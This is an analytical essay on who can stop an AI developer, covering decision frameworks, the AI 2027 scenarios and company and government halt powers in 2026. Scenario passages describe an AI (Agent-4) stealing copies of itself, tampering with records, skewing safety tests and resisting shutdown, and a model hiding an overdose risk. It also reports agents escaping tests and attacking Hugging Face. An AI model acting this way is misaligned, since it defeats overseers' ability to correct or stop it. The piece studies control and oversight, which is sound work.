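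The head of CeSIA instead objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed when people can change it. He estimates that political will depends on the beliefs of between 100 and 1,000 people. He runs an organisation that tries to persuade them, and tells readers to discount his views accordingly. By his count, 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control. He puts only about three of them at a more advanced stage, and those he names have introduced bills on the subject. With numbers this small, one lost election could noticeably change political will in Congress.

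## The case for modelling who decides, what they know and how they choose

A member of Congress who is terrified of AI takeover can't order a company to stop a training run, and a researcher at the company who has just seen alarming test results usually can't either. A scenario could give both of them plenty of political will and still leave out whether anyone who wants to stop the run can do so.

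The alternative is to divide the human response into three parts. Authority is the power to order a halt to a model's training, internal use or release. Information is what the people with that power know when they decide, and who told them. The decision rule is how they turn that information into a choice, for example by majority vote.

A decision can fail because of who is allowed to decide, what they know or how they choose, even when the other two are fine. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes people walked past him and the marked stop button, until a transit worker stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses this case to show that a stop button isn't enough. Anyone was allowed to press it, and the people passing could see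 the man, so the failure was in the step from seeing to acting.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. With the same AI, changing any one of who decides, what they know or how they choose could have changed the outcome. If the safety team had had the authority to halt Agent-4, it would presumably have done so a month earlier. If the committee had seen the contradictory answers that isolated copies of Agent-4 give in the other ending, some of the six might have voted differently. If continuing had required seven votes, the same 6–4 vote would have stopped Agent-4's use.

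Safety engineers already work with a similar division. In STPA, one of their methods, a controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and chooses its next action based on its own understanding of the process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. STPA distinguishes four ways for an action to go wrong. In the case of a halt, a company might fail to stop a dangerous system, stop a safe one, stop too late, or resume before anyone has found the fault. A scenario that describes a company only as incompetent leaves open which of these mistakes the company made.

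Barrett and colleagues analysed a simple case in which people control one process that contains an AI, and left out the boards and regulators above those people. They call it an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. They see some use for it even with such AI, because designers who can't draw up an effective control structure learn that they shouldn't build the system.

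### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint by an independent researcher and three university authors, is the fullest recent statement of this view. It responds to the heads of leading AI companies, who had said in September that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control is whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A laboratory could have a working off switch that nobody is allowed to use, and a chief executive could have the authority to shut down a system that has already copied itself elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues write about institutions and assume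 that technical control works, so their argument covers a takeover scenario only until the AI can resist being switched off.

They use "control" to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what happened, and that those people have something to lose if they don't. Being able to warn or publish a report isn't enough. By this standard the safety team in AI 2027 has no control, because it detects the problem and challenges the decision but can't stop the system or reverse what happened. Some decisions, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, can't be reversed, so the only real control over them comes beforehand.

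Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

To illustrate the question about insiders, they describe a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" is enough to pause the launch. In AI 2027, objections from four out of ten decision-makers were not enough to force a pause.

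Any company could answer these questions with vague reassurance, so an answer must meet four requirements. It needs a named person who owns the decision, a date when the arrangement took or will take effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never used or tested a stop may still pass by admitting it. "Our safety committee takes these risks extremely seriously" fails all four requirements. A company would pass if it could say that Maria Lind has been able to halt any training run since 1 March, that she has changed six of the forty plans she reviewed, and that outside inspectors watched her test the shutdown in May.

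The framework requires a stop that someone has used or tested because institutions don't always use the powers they have on paper. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them, and had worried about the bank for years. But it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. A framework that recorded only the regulator's legal authority would have described that authority accurately but predicted the wrong outcome.

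For the question about AI building AI, the paper proposes publishing two clocks. One shows how long a company took to build a model, from the start of training until it was ready for release. The other shows how long an independent team with full access took to check it, using a review whose contents were settled in advance. Suppose a company builds a model every 90 days and its only review team needs 120 days for each. The first review ends on day 210, a month after the second model is ready. The team can't start on the fourth model until day 450, when the fifth is ready too. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog review debt, meaning that a company moves on to a new model before anyone has properly assessed the last one's problems.

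They want each company to say in advance what it must finish before taking the next step, using a pre-committed trigger, which is a written condition that requires a stated response when it is met. They also want companies to record how long they take to understand a warning sign. OpenAI took about two months in its 2026 incident. They don't claim that a company is safe when checking takes less time than building, because a long review can be poor and a short one excellent.

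The decision rule is the weakest part of their account. Their conditions for institutional control don't include how sure the named person should be before stopping. They recognise that a low threshold would disrupt safe work and a high one would let danger through, but they leave it to a later contract to set how much evidence a stop requires. Their insistence on independence partly makes up for this, since someone whose bonus depends on a release may need more persuading to stop it. Still, two companies could answer all three questions perfectly and then make opposite choices on the same evidence. A company also may not decide as one person would, a problem familiar from Graham Allison's models of government decisions.

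Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on theories of accountability and regulation, but say that none of them establishes that their proposed measures will work. They also list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the annual public testing of British coins, which they call illustrations rather than evidence. They picked examples that fit their principles, so the list can't show how often such mechanisms succeed. They disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

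### What people could change

A company can act on advice to name the person who may order a halt, whereas advice to improve the human response is too vague to act on. Asking who has that authority can also reveal surprising gaps.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, built a model of a generic AI developer from companies' published safety frameworks, legislation and other public documents, then looked for who was responsible for each task. Four tasks had no named owner, including reporting incidents and using the power to pause or restrict the AI's work. They found someone who could expand a system's deployment, but nobody who could cut it back. A writer who simply rated the developer's competence would have had no reason to look for these gaps. Companies may well have people in these roles without saying so publicly,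 so the findings describe their public commitments and not how they work internally.

Modelling who decides, what they know and how they choose as separate parts also helps in choosing a remedy. Carlucci and colleagues consider a safety team that shuts down an AI agent only after it has done harm. The team may have recognised the danger at once and then waited for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Quicker approval would solve the problem only in the first case.

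Different people can also change different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a laboratory needs nobody else's agreement to publish who holds each power. Pension funds can ask about this before investing, and hospitals can ask before buying. Giving an outside supervisor the power to stop a training run would take a contract, and the researchers think it would take a law to bind companies that refuse to sign one.

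### Whether better institutions change the outcome

All this could be true and still make no difference to whether AI takes over. The outcome might be the same whoever decides, whatever they know and however they choose.

A better institution reduces takeover risk only if a warning arrives while a halt can still work, the institution is more likely to order a halt, and the halt prevents the takeover instead of just postponing it. Suppose a timely warning arrives in half of all scenarios, a better institution halts 60% of the time instead of 20%, and a quarter of halts prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened. The better institution then reduces the risk by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or five percentage points. If timely warnings arrive in only 2% of scenarios, the reduction is 0.2 percentage points. These numbers are made up, but the example illustrates a gap in the argument, because its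 supporters discuss whether someone would halt much more than whether a halt would work.

In at least one real case, two deciders disagreed about the same evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A demonstration showed a way around the filters. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and already known, and said that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. The American government disagreed and, three days after the release, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

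If Anthropic alone had decided, Fable 5 would presumably have stayed on sale, so it mattered who had the authority. Perez adds that Anthropic and the government disagreed about what evidence should justify a stop and who should have the final say on whether the model was safe. But the government was worried about misuse, not misalignment, and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. We don't know whether it prevented any harm.

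Perez also looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had AI models from two rival companies classify each incident separately, and settled their disagreements by a procedure he fixed in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers, and 32 from an automatic cut-off in the system itself.

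In 340 of the incidents without a stop, somebody had the power to stop the system but didn't, so the explanation must lie in what people knew and how they chose. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the means to carry it out. Perez judged that people lacked the legal authority in 506 of these and the technology in 126.

So institutions do most of the stopping, but that doesn't show that different institutions would have acted differently. To show that, we would need to compare how different kinds of institution handled similar incidents. The figure of 506 also depends on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar content spread on platforms as legal gaps. The two AI models agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Stops that quietly prevented harm are also less likely to reach the database.

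The balance is reversed for systems that act with little supervision, which are the closest to those in takeover scenarios. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 incidents with these systems where a stop was possible but absent. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Only two incidents in the whole collection involved a system that resisted being stopped. This is thin evidence about takeover, but it suggests that giving someone authority would often have achieved little without a better way to stop the machine.

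Role-playing games provide some evidence about whether it matters who is in charge. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that are competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. The companies generally ended up racing each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. This supports Critch's view that competition leads to much the same outcome whoever is in charge, although the designers built the game to resemble a race.

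However, changing the players doesn't change the powers that come with each role. We can learn something from the games about what happens when a different person becomes chief executive, but very little about what happens when a different body can overrule the chief executive. The facilitators' impressions are more encouraging on that point. Cooperation was hard, and it usually happened only when a government stepped in, either by partnering with companies or by nationalising them. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. These are recollections, not results from a controlled test, but a test would be easy to design. The organisers could give each company's head of safety a veto in half of the games and compare the outcomes with those of the other half.

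## The case that the decision comes too late to matter

Giving a company's head of safety a veto helps only if the AI stops when she uses it, and some people doubt that it would. They argue that by the time a committee meets, a sufficiently capable misaligned system may already be supplying the committee's information and running the company's security, or may be able to resist an order to stop. The committee's vote would then not change the outcome.

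On this view, it doesn't matter how the committee votes. Critch would also leave the committee out of the story, but because he expects almost any committee to vote to continue. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in AI 2027 that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI", and that everything else gets steamrolled.

Human choices still matter, but the ones that can affect the outcome happen earlier. The last effective decision point is the last moment at which a human choice could still change whether a takeover happens, and it may come long before anyone thinks of meeting to decide what to do.

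### A shutdown order that fails

Kokotajlo has admitted that AI 2027's slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when it would probably find some way to resist. The AI Futures Project explored that possibility in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where the two main changes to AI 2027 are that Agent-4 fights back and that OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it.

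The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. People respond better than they do in AI 2027, so the story is a useful test of whether a better response is enough.

They get a clear warning in early summer. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses its drugs, and the model removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four intensive-care patients die. The company's researchers discover that the model knew an overdose was possible and didn't mention it. NeuroMorph withdraws the model immediately, and Congress makes the leading companies hand over their models for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. (One reader thought it would take about 10,000 deaths to produce a reaction like this, and that the resulting policy would probably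 be wrong anyway.)

In September OpenBrain's researchers write their memo about Agent-4, as in AI 2027. But Agent-4 has planned for this. In early October it helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and nobody at OpenBrain notices. The hackers take the copy to DeepCent, where a misaligned model called Deep-1 already runs most of the research, and the two AIs agree to work together. The memo then leaks on 10 October.

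The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under Department of Energy supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to design. Elara-3 is aligned, and it becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. They do conclude that a misaligned model this capable could probably resist retraining, so the only remedy would be to shut it down. The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4.

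This decision is hard to fault. The President has the authority to give the order, he doesn't have to take the company's word, and he acts without waiting for proof. DeepCent even freezes its own copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, although Deep-1 has steered most of its experts towards doubting the American findings. Agent-4 loses its place in both countries but survives, because by then there are copies in other parts of the world that neither government knows about.

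In November Agent-4 makes itself freely available and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. Washington threatens sanctions against anyone who uses it and offers computing power to governments that accept inspections, but more than a dozen governments choose Agent-4, which gradually gains control of much of their military technology. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. America retaliates against Iran but goes no further.

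Without a world war, the misaligned AIs have little chance of taking over, so they offer Elara-3 a deal to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 agrees and tells the White House. The public learns only of an arms control treaty, which a new AI designed by the other three will enforce. Humanity survives and settles other galaxies, but it never gets back the three-quarters.

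The AI Futures Project presents this ending as uncertain. Kokotajlo finds the sudden crises and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says things like this happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. The main author thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, which would have led to an attempted AI takeover and a world war. He wrote the version where the deal holds partly because it was easier to work out.

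The President's order comes too late to stop Agent-4, but it still changes what people are left with, even in a scenario designed to show a shutdown failing. Agent-4 loses its American computing power, and the government later transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Elara-3 can then improve until its rivals would rather bargain than fight. If the President had let Agent-4 keep running, it would presumably have gone on building successors that shared its goals, as it does in AI 2027's race ending.

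An earlier choice at Elaris may matter just as much. In the spring, OpenBrain and NeuroMorph switch to models that reason in a form people can't read, which makes the models much more capable. Elaris tries this too but finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and keeps its model's reasoning in text because it values its reputation for reliability. The model stays honest about its own behaviour, which helps Elaris notice and correct problems when it builds Elara-3. This product decision, which probably nobody outside Elaris would have noticed, is part of the reason the President has an aligned model to turn to by October.

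### Would Agent-4 have let the committee vote?

Soon after AI 2027 came out, a reader asked why Agent-4 does nothing when its developers cut off its shared memory. Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and knows how the company detects misalignment, so it should be able to tell that its developers have caught it.

One of the scenario's authors replied that he had considered this and kept the story as it was. Agent-4's skills might be uneven, he said, making it superb at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get its way. If it was good enough, the race ending already showed the result, and the objection was a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely. The committee might also have decided out of Agent-4's sight and acted before it could react. Trying to escape while the evidence was still coming in would have been very risky for Agent-4.

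The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, and listed several things Agent-4 could have done that seemed safer. Cutting off the memory would also have taken planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The author conceded these were plausible strategies but wasn't sure they were low-risk. He said nothing like this had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best the team had received so far.

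The wargames are weak evidence here because people play the AI, and a much cleverer system might think of moves they miss. The point about uneven skills is better. Today's systems are much better at some things than others, and an AI that is brilliant at research could plausibly misread a divided committee. But relying on this weakness is odd, because the author's reply gives no reason to expect it to last, and in the race ending Agent-4's successor has overcome it by November.

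MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives one researcher's opinion and not the institute's, is harsher. It calls the race ending the only realistic path in the story and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". It describes the slowdown ending as an exercise in hope, which it considers fine as long as readers know that.

### Deceived, too slow or unable to enforce the order

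People who say the decision comes too late may mean that the human decision-makers are deceived, that they are too slow, or that nobody can carry out their order. These are separate claims, since a committee could have perfect information and still be too slow, or act quickly on false information. The last effective decision point is different under each claim.

If the humans are deceived, they have the power and time to stop the system, but it controls what they know. This description fits AI 2027 best in the month after the October vote, when Agent-5 can influence what the committee sees. It fits the vote itself less well, because the committee's evidence then comes from human researchers who are worried about Agent-4. Similarly, if a charity lets its treasurer audit his own accounts, the trustees can still vote on the accounts every year, but their important decision was to make him the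 auditor. For an AI company, the equivalent is the moment when it starts to rely on a system, or on others like it, for evidence about whether that system is safe.

This needn't make every later decision worthless. In the scenario about competing AIs, Agent-4 makes the test results ambiguous but fails to make itself look innocent. Ambiguous results are enough for a President who will act on a probability above one half, though they wouldn't be for one who wanted proof. He can also compare them with another AI's assessment. The main author draws the general lesson that governments advised by the aligned model make better and better decisions, while those that rely on Agent-4 or DeepCent's model make worse ones. So a government's competence in December depends partly on which adviser it picked in October.

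Slowness is a separate problem. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* compares people overseeing such a system to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of his company's speed. While he spends a day reading a report, seven weeks pass at the company. Agent-4 has the same speed advantage, so a two-hour committee meeting gives each of its copies a hundred hours to think, and a month between the researchers' memo and the vote gives each copy more than four years.

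But deliberation gives the system time only if it keeps running while people talk. In AI 2027, Agent-4 keeps working through both rounds of discussion. If OpenBrain had suspended Agent-4 when the memo appeared, the committee could have taken a month to decide and lost ground only to DeepCent. The last effective decision is then the one that settles what the AI does while people deliberate, and somebody normally makes it well before there is any cause for alarm.

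Agent-4 may also get things done more slowly than its thinking speed implies. A commenter on an early draft of AI 2027 expected people to still be better than AI in mid-2027 at tasks that take a week or longer, because experiments use a lot of computing power and real-world feedback takes time. If that is right, Agent-4's four years of thinking might produce far less than four years of progress, and the committee would have more time to decide.

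MIRI's researcher expects a more ordinary kind of government delay. The researcher imagines the White House pushing the leading companies to work together, perhaps through something like AI 2027's committee. This would take time, during which the companies would be developing models as capable as Agent-4. So the government might not finish setting up a body to make the decision until after the system in question had arrived.

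The claim that nobody can carry out the order is the most serious, because better information and faster meetings wouldn't solve that problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues assume that the off switch works, but in this case it doesn't. The dates in the competing-AIs scenario show how little time there might be. The memo circulates at the end of September, the theft happens in early October, and the President gives his order in late October. For a few days OpenBrain's leaders could perhaps have stopped Agent-4 completely, but the President never could, although he had more authority and made a better decision.

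Even those few days might overstate the time available, since Agent-4 had been making its plans before the memo existed. It is safer to place the last effective decision at the point when OpenBrain gave the system responsibility for its own security. That probably seemed like ordinary delegation, since Agent-4 was better at the job than anyone else. And if no company can control a system of this kind, the last effective decision is whether to build it at all. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* supports this view, arguing that developers are much closer to building superintelligence than to being able to control it. Plan A also puts the important choice before such a system exists.

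A scenario framework can represent this without much difficulty. It would record who decides, what they know, and whether their order would still work when they give it. If a company hands its security to an AI in June and a committee votes in October, the scenario has two decision points, and the one in June may matter more.

### What the halts of 2026 tell us

An obvious reply is that developers have halted their models successfully, without having to fight them. OpenAI paused training in 2026, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

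A successful halt is good evidence that competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but it is much weaker evidence that a far more capable misaligned system would stay off. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that shutdown orders will work on such a system. If they will, they would work on today's models perhaps 99% of the time. If they won't, they would still work on today's models perhaps 95% of the time, because these models are too weak to do much to resist. One successful halt should then raise your confidence from 50% to about 51%.

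The evidence would be stronger if AI abilities grow in small steps. One commenter on AI 2027 expects several companies to release new models quickly, each only slightly better than the last. The first model to resist a shutdown would then be only a little more capable than one that hadn't, and it might resist clumsily enough for people to notice and stop it in time. But a model that plans ahead has no reason to resist until it expects to succeed, so a long run of successful shutdowns could end without warning.

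If orders do stop working at some level of ability, the decisions that count are those people make before AI reaches that level, possibly including the ones they are making now. But the earlier people decide, the weaker their evidence of danger. A MIRI researcher expects that by August 2027 there will be several cases of AI agents trying to escape their data centres or lying to their operators, and that basically only alignment researchers will care.

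## Who has the authority to stop an AI developer

In AI 2027, a committee of executives and officials can order OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, a model the company has never released. No real developer answers to a committee like that. In December 2026, executives, boards, a nonprofit, a trust, several governments and the courts each have some authority over the leading AI companies, but few of them could order a company to stop using an unreleased model.

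People have different powers over an AI company. Some can only advise. Others can block a model's release to customers, stop its training and internal use, or replace whoever makes these decisions.

The power that public documents describe most clearly is the power to block releases. It would not have helped against Agent-4, which was dangerous while OpenBrain was using it for its own research. It also would not have helped in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

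### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, assesses how dangerous a model is. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Altman can therefore ignore the group's recommendations.

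The Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and much of its authority comes from a deal with two state attorneys general. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object if the nonprofit kept certain powers, and the two sides signed a memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025). Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes all of OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This allows the committee to act if the thresholds turn out to be wrong.

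That clause covers releases and doesn't mention training. Another clause promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including those that concern model development. This could easily cover a training run, or a decision to put thousands of agents to work on OpenAI's own research. But the details are in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, points out that OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as safety and security. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the committee may veto.

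OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, so somebody at the company can stop training. The public documents don't show whether the committee could have ordered that pause if Altman had opposed it.

OpenAI has also promised, in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, to stop further development when a model's abilities reach the "critical" level. But OpenAI can rewrite this policy. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, which doesn't include the promise to stop development.

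The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the nonprofit's power over directors among OpenAI's commitments, along with a rule that directors must ignore investors' financial interests when they decide about safety.

Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. One exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors see, but he has no vote there. Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, has a similar position. The nonprofit's board might have to make the kind of decisive choice that nobody in particular faces in "What failure looks like" or the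 other story Christiano wrote.

The attorneys general can oversee these arrangements but can't run them. OpenAI must notify Bonta's office before making any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. If Bonta or his successor objected, the dispute would go next to San Francisco's Superior Court. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive the sale.

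### Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three. Each founder has one vote on how to use that 50.1% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust.

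The Trust therefore has a strong power to replace the people in charge, but only in stages. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees want to halt a model and Amodei doesn't, they must persuade or replace their four directors. Those four must then outvote the other three and either order Amodei to halt the model or dismiss him. If this took three weeks, a model as fast as Agent-4 could make three years' worth of progress in AI algorithms in the meantime, unless somebody had suspended it first.

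Stokel-Walker couldn't establish who has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who has studied the company's prospectus, told him he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee whose members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official. The published accounts of the prospectus don't mention any power for the committee to block a release.

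Frazier also calls the Trust a gamble on the character of its trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make them less willing to oppose the founders.

Amodei has himself used the power to stop training. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which the company won't use that model for research on improving future models. Business Standard reports that he described the delay as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Decisions like the 14-day wait matter most in takeover scenarios because they limit how AI helps to build AI before anyone outside the company has seen the model. But Amodei can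 presumably cancel the wait, since he imposed it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about who could stop a model at the other leading American developers, but ownership is part of the answer. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and has long held a majority of its shareholder votes, so directors who tried to dismiss him could lose their own seats. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together long held most of the votes. xAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. None of the three has a nonprofit or trust above it that can choose directors.

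The companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, should cover the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best framework on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

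Most of the frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who has a veto. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and three other companies mentioned a related role. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

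The researchers scored what the documents promise, and a company might have much clearer unpublished rules. Their scores also date from December 2025, before OpenAI wrote its second framework. But the wording now matters legally, because SB 53, a 2025 Californian law, requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company can break a promise to stop training when a test gives a certain result, but it's hard to see how it could break a promise to consider stopping.

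### Governments

The European Commission can block releases without relying on a company's own documents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But this power covers models on the European market, and it isn't clear that it would reach a training run in Texas or a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

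In the United States, the White House accord of September 2026 gives nobody the power to stop an AI developer. President Trump signed it with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it is voluntary. On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. If the companies do all this, the accord will add several people who can advise but can't order a halt. An auditor who finds a serious danger could tell the company and perhaps the White House.

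The federal government can force a withdrawal without any accord, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But that order only restricted who could use the models, and the same kind of order would not affect a model with no outside users.

California may go furthest. SB 53 makes large developers report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't let the state shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 that would have required a "kill switch". After the escapes and cyberattacks of 2026, he ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Their report came out in November.

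Under the report's recommendations, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it, but the halt would stand while the court considered the case. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises the plan, adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

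This is the clearest proposal so far to let an outside body stop training. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and access to the systems. Independent testers would regularly check that a model couldn't resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The state would also have a standby power to cap automated AI research, meaning the use of AI to build the next AI, although the report recommends against imposing a cap yet.

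According to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the state would act only when the developer can't or won't contain the system. A legal order could persuade an unwilling company to act, but it would achieve nothing if the company were unable to contain the system. Stopping the system would then depend on whether someone else, such as the cloud provider, could cut it off. State officials accept that it would be hard to disable a model already running on outside servers, which is where Agent-4's copies end up in the scenario about competing AIs.

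None of this is law. Newsom wanted legislators to pass the proposal before he leaves office on 4 January, but they meet only briefly in early December. An expert interviewed for KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) expected the issue to wait for the new governor, Xavier Becerra. Newsom also planned an executive order so that agencies could start preparing. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). That phrase could mean the whole proposal or something much weaker.

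Some developers also want governments to have more power. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing, outside assessments and government powers to restrict dangerous deployments. These measures would help with misuse by the public, but they again concern deployment, so a government that fully followed his advice might still have no say over a training run.

### Courts

A judge can order a company to change almost anything about how it works, including how it trains and tests its models, but somebody has to sue first. The attorneys general are the obvious candidates to sue OpenAI. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to benefit all of humanity. Anthropic has no charity above it, so attorneys general lack this particular authority over it.

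On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that the company misled people about its safety practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

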